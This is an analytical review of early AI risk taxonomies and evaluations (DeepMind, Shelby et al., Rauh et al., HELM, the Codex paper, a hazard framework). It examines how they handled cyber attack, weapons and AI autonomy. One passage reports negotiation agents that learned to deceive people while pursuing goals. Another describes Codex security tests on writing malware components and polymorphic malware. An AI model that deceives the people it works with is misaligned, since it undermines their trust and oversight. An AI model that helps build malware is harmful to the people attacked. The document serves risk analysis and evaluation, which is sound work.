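The thirteenth entry in the 2021 list was titled "Assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use". Like every entry in the first five areas, it opened with an invented exchange. A user asks for a trojan, a malicious program in disguise, to break into the Panama Canal Authority's computers, and the model supplies code that works or nearly works.

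The argument that followed was that code written by language models still needed a person to check and correct it, but that larger models might write simple working programs with less and less correction. People could then use them to produce malware, or code that would "underpin harmful technologies such as autonomous weapon systems". The text of the entry contains nothing else about weapons. The quoted phrase concerns software for machines that choose their own targets, and it cites no source. The entry does not cover explosives or poisons, though its title might lead a reader to expect them.

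The team relied on two papers for evidence. OpenAI's Codex paper suggested that tools like Codex might lower the cost of polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its features to evade detection. The other paper reported that GPT-2 could write false descriptions of cyber threats that expert analysts believed were real. Such descriptions are dangerous because they take analysts' time away from real threats.

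The entry is about 200 words long without its title and sample exchange, the shortest of the four entries on malicious uses. The entry on disinformation has about 500 words and includes several pieces of evidence.

By June 2022 the entry was titled "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats" and had shrunk to two sentences, about 75 words in total. It no longer mentions the canal, the forecast about code that needs less correction or weapon systems. One sentence repeats the suggestion about polymorphic malware, and it is the only one about the possibility that a model might write an attack. The other is about disinformation. It repeats the point about distracting specialists but leaves out that the false reports had fooled experts.

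Much of this is part of a general shortening of the text. The removal of weapons is different, because keeping the word in the title would have taken almost no space. Weidinger and colleagues gave no reason. They may have dropped the claim because it had no source, which would be a fair editorial judgement. An overview table in the appendix still lists "Weaponisation or production of malicious code" among the harms of malicious use, so the cut may not have been very deliberate. The same table cites the Codex paper as evidence on cyber security, but in the row for human-computer interaction, where it makes no sense.

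Neither version gives the malware entry its own remedy. This was normal in 2021, when the team discussed remedies in a separate chapter, organized by where in a model's life each risk began. For intentional harm, the team suggested careful norms for publishing models, regulation, and denying access to people who want to do damage. In 2022 the team moved remedies into the entries, but only for observed risks. The only 2022 remedies that cover malware are in the introduction to malicious uses, which recommends releasing models responsibly and monitoring how people use them.

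The 2022 version dropped a second passage relevant to cyber attack. In 2021 the area on information hazards had noted that GPT-2's training text contained discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share and repair code, and that some of these might describe unfixed security flaws. A model could reveal such flaws to someone who would never have found the discussion, without writing any code. In 2022 the team replaced this passage with a finding that Copilot, a coding tool built on Codex, had leaked working API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services.

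### How the labels decided the space

In 2021, the labels "observed" and "anticipated" had little effect on the entries. Each entry included a standard line, which called for a mitigation strategy and benchmarks if the risk was observed and for further analysis if it was anticipated. The discussion after that line could be long even for an anticipated risk, such as disinformation, which got 500 words.

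In 2022 the team began using the labels "observed" and "anticipated" to decide how much space each risk got. Each observed risk had a numbered entry with a paragraph of evidence and a paragraph on mitigation. The anticipated risks in each area shared one heading at the end and were "outlined at a coarser level of detail".

Disinformation crossed that line between the two versions. Its new entry has about 300 words, four times as many as the one on cyber threats, and discusses remedies in some detail. The team recommended limiting and monitoring the use of models, and it considered programs that detect machine-written text. One study had found that a model called Grover was the best detector of its own output. The team also recognised that detection would not be enough, because the same article might be satire or propaganda. Telling them apart would require looking into the user's intent,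 which might compromise privacy.

The evidence for disinformation had hardly changed, though. Both versions cite a college student whose GPT-3 blog post made international news, and research in which readers had trouble recognising model-written fake news. The 2022 appendix adds one study of propaganda, from December 2021. Neither version describes a real campaign that used a language model. The fake comments that disrupted an American public consultation in 2017 came from bots that predated GPT-2.

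The standard for separating observed from anticipated risks changed between 2021 and 2022. In 2021 an anticipated risk was one that still lacked "real-world manifestations". In 2022 an observed risk was one that researchers had evidence of in language models, so a demonstration was enough. Part of the cyber entry also met the 2022 standard, because false threat reports generated by GPT-2 had deceived professional analysts. That is at least as good a demonstration as a blog post that deceived casual readers, but the team left the finding among the anticipated risks.

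Some other risks were labelled observed on weak evidence. Both versions gave that label to stereotypes spread by assistants with female names and voices. The evidence came from commercial voice assistants, although the team had noted in 2021 that most dialogue products didn't yet run on language models. The 2021 version also listed leading users to unethical acts as observed, because GPT-3 did barely better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions. That result suggests a poor grasp of ethics, but it isn't evidence that any user acted on bad advice. The 2022 version moved unequal access from observed to anticipated, although the appendix still cited evidence for it.

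Most of these decisions can be defended individually, but together they favour harms that researchers were already measuring. A risk can't be classed as observed until someone tests for it, and DeepMind was unusually well placed to run tests because it had its own large model, Gopher. The 2022 paper repeatedly cites evidence from Gopher, including measurements of the sentiment it attached to social groups, its stereotypes about occupations, its toxic statements and its factual errors. The paper cites no attempt to make Gopher write malware or explain how to make a weapon. Both versions point out that only a few organisations had enough access to large models to assess their risks. The developers' choice of experiments therefore largely determined the labels for harms that outsiders couldn't test.

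### Information hazards and the missing weapons

The second area takes its name from a term that Bostrom (2011) defined broadly in *Information Hazards*. Weidinger and colleagues quoted his definition in full.

The first type of hazard in Bostrom's *Information Hazards* is the data hazard, where specific data create a risk if they spread. The examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The DeepMind team borrowed its category from this classification but put other hazards in it.

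The 2021 overview mentions advice on avoiding taxes, exploiting someone or covering up a crime, then trade secrets, medical diagnoses and private data. Two of the three entries that follow are about privacy. A model may leak personal details from its training text, or it may correctly guess something that nobody told it, such as a user's sexual orientation. The team was right to separate these risks, because cleaning the training text can't prevent a model from guessing correctly based on other people's data.

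The third entry, on sensitive information, comes closest to Bostrom's first type. The team worried that a model might give users information they couldn't otherwise get, because it was secret or because they had no tools to search for it. Its examples were a model that discloses a security weakness at NASA, one that works out which members of parliament would accept a bribe, and one that correctly answers a suicidal person who asks for the most reliable method. The entry's definition would also have covered information about pathogens.

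Neither version mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in its main text. The 2021 version uses the word "weapon" only when discussing code for weapon systems and in one remark that bad legal advice about owning drugs or weapons might lead someone to commit a crime by mistake. That remark is the only mention of weapons in the main text of the 2022 version.

If somebody asks a model how to grow and spread a dangerous bacterium, the area on malicious uses covers the request by definition, because the user intends harm. But the entry that mentions weapons is about writing code, and growing bacteria isn't a coding problem. The team wrote that other malicious uses were possible and that nobody could list them all, which allows for the case without describing it. If the model answers correctly, the case also belongs among information hazards, where the 2021 overview table uses the term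 "safety-critical information". If the answer is wrong, it falls under misinformation, though the entry on leading users to illegal actions is mainly about people who had no bad intentions. The list therefore has room for the request in at least two places, but by the test set out earlier, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are an omission.

The scope rules are only a weak excuse for the omission. Repeating a known laboratory procedure requires accurate recall of technical text, not planning or a robot. GPT-2 could already reproduce stretches of its training text word for word, and researchers estimated that at least one in a thousand of its samples consisted of copied text. A 2021 model might still have made mistakes in recalling a long procedure. The team had good evidence that models mixed truth with invention, and it could have argued that useful help with a weapon was several step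 changes away, but it didn't.

The category also affected the remedies. For information hazards, the team's 2022 recommendations were responsible release and algorithmic tools such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from a dataset. Differential privacy can protect a phone number that appears once in the training text, but it would give little protection against a model revealing how to make a nerve agent, because the method isn't a fact about a person and may appear in many documents. Remedies that might help, such as removing certain technical texts or training a model to refuse certain questions, appear elsewhere in the 2022 paper. The team proposed that developers could make models give a blank answer on sensitive subjects, but it was thinking of medicine and law and wanted to prevent wrong answers rather than correct ones.

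In 2021 the team wrote that openness can protect people as well as endanger them, and doubted that there were simple ways to stop dangerous information without censorship or losing useful knowledge. Those doubts apply strongly to biology, where vaccine makers and attackers can use the same facts.

Another of Bostrom's ideas, the attention hazard, could explain why the team might have left pathogens out of a public list on purpose, but nothing in either version suggests that it did so. *Types of information hazards*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reproduces his definitions, describes a hazard in which merely drawing attention to a dangerous idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already known. The team printed an invented request for an attack on the Panama Canal's computers, and the phrase "chemical and biological weapons" would hardly have given anyone a new idea.

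### Autonomy, deception and "language agents"

The team deferred to other work on autonomy. In 2021 it pointed readers to a 2012 paper on controlling an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. In 2022 it cited Kenton's paper again, along with Bostrom's book and one other work, for risks from superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most intellectual work that people can.

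Kenton and Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, were co-authors of both versions of the list, and the team thanked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for comments on drafts. Kenton's paper dates from March 2021, when the team was halfway through its work. The team therefore knew about the subject when it wrote the scope section. It chose to leave the subject to a separate literature, which readers could find by following the reference.

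The choice may be inconsistent, because the team cited the same paper for risks that it did include, so it evidently didn't regard all of Kenton's concerns as distant. It cited Kenton when arguing that a model which causes false beliefs deceives people and may create "downstream AI safety risks", and again when discussing the danger of a chatbot that steers people without their knowledge.

Some of the evidence on deception was closely related to autonomy. Both versions cite a 2017 experiment by Mike Lewis and others in which two programs trained with reinforcement learning negotiated with each other in ordinary language. The programs learned to deceive "simply by trying to achieve their goals", although nobody had designed them to. In the 2021 report, the team took this as a sign that conversational agents might learn to manipulate people if developers trained them in a more targeted way.

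The programs in the same experiment also planned ahead. Before sending a message, a program simulated how the rest of the conversation might go after each possible choice, and the researchers used this to pick messages that would draw a desired response from a human partner. In the 2021 report, DeepMind's team discussed the planning under fraud and scams, as something a swindler could exploit, and the deception under user trust, as a way for a chatbot to extract private information.

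The team didn't connect the two halves, which together describe a program that pursues a goal, looks ahead and misleads people without being instructed to. This is a small example of the risk the team had deferred. It is a very limited one, because the programs bargained in a laboratory and reinforcement learning had given them a goal that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, didn't have. But the team's own rule allowed it to include anticipated risks based on evidence from other language technologies, and it applied that rule to surveillance and jobs. The paper already contained the material for a brief entry on systems that pursue goals.

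In 2022 the team gave nudging, deception and manipulation a separate entry among the anticipated risks, and left out the passage on planning. The shorter version gives few other risks more prominence. The entry describes a conversational agent that exploits well-known human biases "to achieve an overarching objective". It doesn't cover where the objective might come from, or what the agent might do besides talk.

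The appendix of the 2021 report defines "language agents", following Kenton, as machine learning systems "restricted to providing only natural language text-output". Such an agent doesn't browse, buy, delete or run anything, and it affects the world only by influencing a reader. Under this definition, it makes sense to classify deception as a risk of conversation and to look for danger in the relationship between one user and one chatbot.

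The restriction to text is weaker than it sounds, because a computer program is also text. The team's entry on code described tools that might write working programs "increasingly autonomously". Connecting such a tool to a computer that executed its output would create a system that acted, even though the model itself still produced only text. The team came near this point elsewhere in 2021, when it wrote that a model alone might not be enough for malicious use and that a wrongdoer might also have to design a targeted language agent. It treated the agent as a tool for a person to use, and didn't consider what the agent might do on its own.

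The 2022 appendix omits the definition of language agents and the passage about code that needs less and less human correction. In the paper's main text, the word "autonomy" refers only to people, either users whose beliefs a model distorts or workers whose jobs give them less freedom. The paper only implies a risk from autonomous AI, in the sentence that refers readers to the literature on AGI and superintelligence.

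### "Comprehensive"

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues offered "an initial taxonomy", which they called only a starting point that others would need to update. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive taxonomy of these risks and that theirs was comprehensive, though they said the framework would evolve and that they expected to add further risks. Yet the 2022 version omitted the earlier version's mention of weapon systems, its passage on unrepaired software flaws and its definition of language agents.

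The DeepMind team set out to write a comprehensive taxonomy of "ethical and social risks" from operating language models. It put malware and fraud on the list, and the 2021 report had also listed weapon systems, so the team did not define those risks narrowly enough to rule out nerve agents and hacking as security matters.

The team included anticipated risks if it considered them "sufficiently likely to merit attention". If the list is comprehensive, as claimed, then a danger missing from both the list and the scope section was not likely enough to mention. A company checking its model against the list could easily draw that conclusion about biological weapons, although the team probably never made such a judgement and nothing in either version shows that it discussed them.

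Many researchers started from the list. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, adopted the 2022 version as the first draft of its own classification, partly because that version was among the most cited works its compilers had reviewed. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for chatbot users, still compared its categories with the list.

Such readers had one sentence on autonomy, in the scope section, and three references. They had two sentences on malware and a reference to the Codex paper. They had no entry on pathogens or nerve agents, and the only relevant reference was Bostrom's article, cited for its definition.

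## Taxonomies of algorithmic harm and harmful text in 2022

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) took its whole list of harms from a literature review, whereas DeepMind's team had used a review to check a list that began in workshops. It covered every kind of algorithm, including search engines, face recognition and language models. The first version appeared in October 2022 and a revision at a conference in August 2023. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, and the others at McGill University and the Australian National University.

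### A list made from 172 sources

The team carried out a scoping review, a literature review that maps a broad topic and accepts studies of many designs. It searched a large database of computing research for "algorithmic harm", "sociotechnical harm", "AI harm", "ML harm" (machine learning), "data harm", "representational harm", "allocative harm" and a phrase for taxonomies of harm. After removing duplicates, it had 85 papers. It found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of nonprofit and professional organisations, then discarded 38, which left 172.

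Two researchers read the sources independently and gave each new harm a code. The team merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped related ones. Online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent, for instance, went into a group on hate, harassment and violence. Where researchers in the field already agreed on a name for a type of harm, the team kept it. After three rounds of grouping, the team had five categories.

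| Category | What it covers | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms | Unjust beliefs about social groups in a system's inputs and outputs | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
| Allocative harms | Unfair distribution of resources and opportunities | Advertisers chose who saw housing advertisements by race, which left some people with fewer homes to consider |
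| Quality-of-service harms | Worse performance for some groups | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal harms | Damage to relations between people, or to a person's control, health or privacy | After a break-up, a woman discovered that a second person was using an app to connect to her car |
| Societal harms | Large-scale damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Failures of financial algorithms caused sudden market crashes |

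### How a review inherits its field's gaps

The search terms strongly influenced this result. Two of the eight phrases are also category names in the finished taxonomy. Shelby and colleagues included them because these concepts had dominated the machine learning literature on harm since 2017, so the search was bound to return plenty of work on them. A security researcher describing a program that writes malware would more likely call it a threat than an "algorithmic harm", and a biologist worried about pathogens would probably publish outside computing. The inclusion rules would have admitted work by either, if it discussed algorithms and their adverse effects, but the search was unlikely to find it.

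Following citations helps only partly, because researchers mostly cite people who work on similar problems. The team also stopped looking for sources once new ones yielded no new themes, which social scientists call saturation. If the last thirty papers on unfair algorithms add nothing to the previous seventy, a reviewer has probably covered that topic but still doesn't know what other subjects the search missed.

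Shelby and colleagues further narrowed the range of harms considered by defining harms from algorithmic systems as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use in the world. At the time, for example, nobody had experienced an epidemic started with a model's help. They wanted practitioners to anticipate harm, but drew their examples largely from what people had already experienced.

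Grouping the codes then left less room for rare topics. The team reduced 14 codes for representational harms to six subtypes, and 134 codes for interpersonal and societal harms together to nine. Weapons would belong among the societal harms, where the grouping was heaviest, and they appear there in one clause. The entry on political and civic harms mentions that algorithmic systems may "be used as weapons of war", after the erosion of human rights and before surveillance.

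Cyber attack has no entry of its own, although the background section cites the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and a separate taxonomy of the damage that cyber attacks do. The team drew on that taxonomy when describing how harm can disrupt a nation's institutions and services. The categories mention attacks only in the entry on privacy, which refers to "privacy attacks or security violations". In summarising the literature, the team also took examples of stereotyping and lost income from DeepMind's 2022 paper, but left out its two sentences on malware.

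In the taxonomy, "autonomy" means people's control over their own lives, which an algorithm may reduce by profiling them or deciding what they see. The taxonomy comes closest to covering harmful action by a machine when it mentions collisions as an example of a safety failure that injures people.

Shelby and colleagues noted that scholars may have failed to recognise many harms, and concluded that in some areas "the range of possible harms is likely under articulated". They didn't say which harms these might be. In discussing the gaps, they focused mostly on people whose experience academic research leaves out, especially outside the West, and they recommended working with marginalised communities. Such work would improve the account of discrimination but would do little to identify dangers that haven't yet harmed anyone. They gave code generation as an example of a technology so new that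 researchers might have little evidence of its harms. They also warned that any taxonomy, including their own, could make practitioners less imaginative.

The team had asked how computing researchers conceive of harm, so their map of that research should leave out what the researchers had not discussed. But the team also wanted a practical tool, mainly for practitioners who knew little about harms. These practitioners can't tell whether a danger is missing because it is unlikely or because it fell outside the search terms.

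### Six characteristics of harmful text

A list of harms doesn't tell an engineer how to test for them. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) was an attempt to close that gap. Its twelve authors were all at DeepMind, and most had worked on the company's list of twenty-one risks. They presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, as guidance for people who design benchmarks, which are standard tests made up of a dataset and a rule for scoring a model's output. They proposed six characteristics for designers to consider:

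1. **Definition of harm.** Designers should state which real effect on people their score is meant to approximate.
2. **Representation, allocation and capability.** The first two follow the distinction from fairness research. Rauh and colleagues added capability fairness, meaning that a model performs equally well for different groups or has a good reason not to.
3. **Instance or distribution.** A single slur is harmful by itself. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male does harm across many outputs.
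4. **Context.** "They should all be killed" sounds like a threat until one reads the sentence before it, which is about faulty experiments. The application and the surrounding culture matter too.
5. **Recipient.** Text can harm the people it describes, its reader, a person it claims to speak for, or society as a whole.
6. **Demographic groups.** Designers should decide which groups to compare and how a text reveals who belongs to them.

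The paper then applied these characteristics to 17 existing benchmarks. Most were tests that researchers had already run on the large models GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1 or on smaller models, and the rest could easily be adapted. Like the scoping review, this survey could only describe what the field had already built.

The benchmarks were rather alike. All were in English, and most scored short pieces of text. Only four tested for single harmful outputs. All but three included harm to the people described in the text. None directly measured unfair distribution of resources, although researchers had been writing about such harm for years. The benchmarks covered gender more often than any other group characteristic.

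RealToxicityPrompts, one of the 17, illustrates how such a test works. Its designers cut sentences from the web in half and gave a model the first half. The model completed each sentence 25 times, and a program called the Perspective API scored every completion for toxicity. One of the two results is the chance that at least one completion in 25 scores above 0.5. If a model produces such a completion with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, that chance is

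1 − (1 − *p*)^25

When *p* is 1 per cent, the result is about 22 per cent. The same measure would have suited repeated requests for malware, but in this test it was applied to offensive language.

### Correct instructions

A polite, correct explanation of how to make a nerve agent would probably get a low toxicity score from the Perspective API, which counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness would probably drive people out of a conversation. According to the appendix of *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, the benchmark TruthfulQA counts an output as harmful if it is untruthful, so it would flag the instructions only if they were wrong. Tests of bias wouldn't flag them, since they don't mention any social group. The most likely exception is a benchmark of chatbot conversations in which human raters judge whether each reply is safe. The raters might well object to the instructions, but without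 training in chemistry they couldn't tell whether the instructions would work.

The six characteristics that Rauh and colleagues proposed cover harm to society better than the 17 benchmarks in their table. Their example of such harm was someone using a language model for weapons research. None of the benchmarks has society as the recipient of harm, and Rauh and colleagues acknowledged that tests usually measure narrow features of a text. A score for conspiracy theories, for instance, doesn't show whether such theories weaken democracy.

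The other characteristics fit the nerve agent recipe badly. The reader of the recipe is the attacker, who benefits from it. The text is hard to classify as harmful by itself, because a safety inspector could read the same words and do no harm. A model that helped people of every background equally well would even score highly on capability fairness. Rauh and colleagues also left severity and timing for later work, though both would help to separate an insult from instructions for a mass killing.

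The harm in this case depends on the model's uplift, which is how much the recipe adds to what the reader already knows or could easily find online. Uplift can't be judged from a sample of text alone, because a beginner may learn a great deal from a recipe and a chemist may learn nothing.

Experts could still usefully have checked whether a model's instructions were accurate and complete, just as toxicity tests use a score as a stand-in for real offence. That would have measured a dangerous ability, though not the harm itself. The six characteristics allow such a benchmark, but none of the 17 examples gave designers a template for one.

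### From categories to measurements

In November 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a much larger attempt at measurement, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Until then developers had chosen their own tests, and the average model had been tested on only 17.9 per cent of HELM's core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96 per cent and gave every model the same kind of prompt.

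HELM had 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions, summarising news and detecting toxic comments. For each one the team tried to apply seven metrics:

- accuracy;
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness to changes such as typing errors;
- fairness, including performance when the text is in another dialect;
- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

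The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. It also used 26 further scenarios to run seven targeted evaluations, which covered language, knowledge, reasoning, memorisation and copyright, disinformation, bias, and toxicity.

Building on earlier fairness research, Liang and colleagues compared how well models predicted tweets by Black and white Americans, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). The most accurate model on this test, Meta's OPT, scored 1.506 for white English and 2.114 for African American English, about 40 per cent higher. Bias and toxicity in the text the models generated were low on average in the core scenarios. The team measured toxicity with the Perspective API, with extensive caveats.

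Liang and colleagues wrote that research on harms was still young, so they followed the taxonomies in "Stochastic Parrots", the Stanford report of 2021, DeepMind's 2022 paper and the work of Rauh and colleagues. They picked disinformation and copyright as the most pressing concerns when malicious people have access to a model.

For disinformation, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models built on a study that had identified six ways a language model could help a propagandist, and tested two of them. Models had to write headlines supporting a given claim, such as that people had made COVID-19, and short social media posts meant to set groups against each other. The team chose these tasks partly because disinformation researchers cared most about them and partly because short texts are cheap to evaluate in large numbers. For copyright, the team gave models the openings of passages from books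 and of functions from the Linux operating system, and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word. To save money, it took only one completion per prompt, and it acknowledged that taking many more would have come closer to showing the worst case.

No test measured whether a model could write malware, find a flaw in software, help someone make a weapon or pursue a long task by itself. HELM did test some of the underlying abilities, with questions on specialised knowledge from 57 subjects and, for models trained on code, two sets of programming problems. But it treated these as tests of capability, where a higher score is better, so a model that became good enough at programming to write an attack would have received a better score.

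HELM was designed to make such gaps visible. Liang and colleagues complained that earlier benchmarks were collections of whatever datasets were at hand, so they first laid out everything they might want to test and then marked what they had left out. Each scenario combined a task, a subject area and a language. The resulting grid can show that nobody has tested question answering in a neglected English dialect, for example, because the task and the dialect are both already on it. For harms, the team started from the published taxonomies, which barely mentioned malware and left out nerve agents. Because the grid only reveals missing combinations of things its designers had thought of, it could not reveal a danger they had not included.

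Liang and colleagues called HELM a "living benchmark" and planned to keep adding to it, so these gaps apply to the November 2022 version.

The table below applies the same three labels as before to the two taxonomies. HELM consists of tests, so its rows record only whether a test existed.

| Work | Risk | Placement in 2022 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Weapons | Marginal listing | One clause on "weapons of war" under political and civic harms |
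| Shelby and colleagues | Cyber attack | Marginal listing at most | A phrase on security violations under privacy; taxonomies of cyber attack appear as related work |
| Shelby and colleagues | Autonomy | Omission | Loss of autonomy happens to people; collisions are one example of a safety failure |
| Rauh and colleagues | Weapons | Marginal listing | Weapons research is the example of harm to society, and no benchmark covers it |
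| Rauh and colleagues | Cyber attack | Omission | The main text names code generation as a use of models but not as a source of harm |
| Rauh and colleagues | Autonomy | Omission | The six characteristics describe text and the people it affects |
| Liang and colleagues | Weapons | No test | Specialised knowledge counts as a capability |
| Liang and colleagues | Cyber attack | No test | Programming counts as a capability |
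| Liang and colleagues | Autonomy | No test | Models answer prompts and complete text |

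## Research of 2021 and 2022 that did examine cyber attack, weapons and autonomy

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model that July and analysed its hazards, including whether its programming skill could help a criminal. HELM, published sixteen months later, treated programming as a skill on which a higher score was better.

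### What Codex could do

The team made Codex by further training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They tested it on 164 small programming problems, which they wrote themselves because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem described a function in English and came with an average of 7.7 automatic tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8 per cent and GPT-3 solved none.

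Codex did much better with more attempts. When the team let it write 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2 per cent of the problems. To estimate the chance of success in *k* attempts at a problem, they generated *n* programs (200 in practice), counted the number *c* that were correct, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose that 2 of 200 programs are correct. One attempt then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but 100 attempts succeed about 75 per cent of the time.

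Unreliability is less of an obstacle for writing code than for propaganda bots. A computer can check code by running it, so a programmer, malicious or not, can benefit from a model that usually fails.

Codex's success rate fell as tasks got longer. Chen and colleagues chained together simple instructions, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and found that each extra step cut the rate by a factor of two to three. Even at a factor of two, nine extra steps would cut it about 500-fold. They thought a strong student finishing an introductory course would solve more of the 164 problems than Codex did.

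OpenAI had to run the generated programs to test them, and the team regarded this as a security risk because generated code is often wrong and GitHub contains malicious programs. They built an isolated environment to stop the code from altering the host computer, staying on it or sending data out. DeepMind's list described language agents as restricted to text, but OpenAI had already connected a model's text to a machine that executed it.

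### The security tests

Chen and colleagues used hazard analysis and considered the severity, probability and distribution of harms. They covered most of the subjects in the taxonomies, including overreliance, bias, jobs and energy. As an example of bias, when they gave Codex the opening of a function for classifying people by race, many of its completions offered only a few categories, and some offered just "white", "black" and "none". They also devoted a section and an appendix of experiments to security.

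In one group of tests they asked Codex for malicious code. It was bad at writing complete malicious programs and struggled with injection attacks, inputs that trick a database or an operating system into running the attacker's commands. It had no trouble writing code that encrypts every file in a folder. Ransomware does this, but so do legitimate programs that protect private files. The team concluded that Codex could write components for a larger attack that someone else had designed.

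Chen and colleagues also had Codex look for security flaws in software. It did worse than even rudimentary static analysis tools, which scan code for known patterns of error, and the team found no case in which using Codex gave a better result. Static analysis tools often miss flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as letting the wrong person approve a payment. The team expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding these.

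Codex offered no advantage over ordinary language models for phishing. It seldom recommended malicious software packages, but it would complete the misspelled name of a fake package if a programmer began typing it. It also wrote insecure code for honest users. In about 30,000 code samples for setting up encryption, Codex models frequently chose settings that cryptographers agree are unsafe, and larger models did not clearly do better than smaller ones.

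The team talked to professional threat analysts and monitored online forums, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They saw enthusiasm for models that write code, mostly free ones, but found nobody discussing their use for malware.

The team judged from all this that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". This is a claim about uplift, because it compares Codex with the tools attackers already had. The evidence supports it only in part. The appendix describes most of the security tests in words, without saying how many attempts the team made or how many failed. No experiment compared beginners who had Codex with beginners who didn't, so the team inferred the effect on people from the model's performance. OpenAI was also assessing a model whose descendants it was selling. Still, the finding fits the coding results, in which the model handled short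 functions but broke down on longer tasks.

Chen and colleagues allowed one possible exception, the polymorphic malware that DeepMind's team later cited. Antivirus programs often recognise malware by comparing it with known samples. Codex can write the same function in many different ways, so a stronger model might produce endless variants that match no sample. The team believed that limits on use and monitoring for abuse could manage this risk in the near term, but warned that these measures might not keep pace with more capable models. They also expected more capable models to change their overall finding, and later models did.

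Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made a similar forecast, without new tests, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda published two months after the Codex paper. They argued that hacking needs specialised skills and that a strong model trained further for hacking might sharply lower that barrier. Cheap automated attacks could then give attackers a lasting advantage over defenders. They called the severity of this risk speculative, but noted that neural networks were quickly learning to write code and interact with the outside world, while few researchers were applying deep learning to security. They proposed research on techniques that clearly favour defenders, such as models that detect intruders or repair insecure code.

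### Ranking hazards step by step

In July 2022, Khlaaf, Mishkin and three colleagues published the method behind OpenAI's analysis in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They adapted it from a procedure that engineers use for systems whose failure can kill people. All five had worked on the Codex paper, though Heidy Khlaaf had since left OpenAI.

Khlaaf and colleagues began by testing what Codex could do. Engineers usually know a machine's abilities roughly before they ask how it might fail, but nobody knew this for language models. The researchers gave Codex increasingly difficult requests and compared the results with what a human programmer should manage. Codex could handle two or three interacting variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed every task that required several processes to run at once without interfering with each other. It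 wrote useful standard code for building machine learning models, but it was far from able to write a whole system, such as the software for an aircraft. An expert had to interpret all the results by hand, which makes the evaluation slow and somewhat subjective.

Next the team listed where hazards might come from, including particular applications, poor design, weak legal oversight and the model's failure to do what users intend. They defined four kinds of loss:

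- **Direct harm:** injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of essential services, or the violation of rights.
- **Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation:** the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming others or themselves.
- **Discriminatory harm:** the output helps to perpetuate systemic harm against a group.
- **Consequential error:** people or institutions make damaging decisions because of false information.

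The team then rated each hazard's severity from 1 to 4 and its likelihood from A to E. They adapted the likelihood scale from an American military safety standard and used the capability tests to inform their estimates. The two ratings together determine what the company should do.

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
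| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
| 4: minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

An unacceptable hazard requires the company to stop operations and fix the problem at once. An undesirable one needs a decision by senior management.

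In one worked example, malicious states or political groups might describe an aerospace or weapons system to Codex and have it write part of the software, making weapons easier to build. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex couldn't write code beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. They rated biased code, such as a program that assumes only two genders, 2B, an unacceptable risk. Controls such as blocking some completions and documenting the model's limits lowered that rating to 2C.

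Khlaaf and colleagues' 2022 hazard analysis put bias ahead of weapons, as the taxonomies did, but for a reason that a later test could overturn. If a stronger model moved the weapons hazard from improbable to remote, the hazard would be rated undesirable, and one more step up in likelihood would make it unacceptable. The team therefore recommended testing the model's abilities throughout the product's life. DeepMind's label "anticipated" came with no such rule for how much attention a risk should get as models improved.

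The scheme has weaknesses in how it rates weapons. A single death counts as catastrophic, so an accident that kills one person gets the same severity rating as a weapon that kills thousands. The suggested controls, which limit the number of requests and the generation of helper functions, change the weapons rating from 1E to 3E. This lowers the severity, although limits on use would make a weapons project less likely to succeed and the finished weapon would be just as deadly. The likelihoods were qualitative judgements because there were no past cases from which to calculate them.

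The list of remedies was much more specific than DeepMind's advice about responsible release and monitoring. Developers could cap requests, look for unusual patterns of use, identify their customers, and block harmful outputs. In the longer term, they could train classifiers to recognise requests for attack code, and remove from the training data software libraries that help people exploit unknown flaws. To choose among these measures, the team recommended the safety engineering principle that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable given the cost of reducing it.

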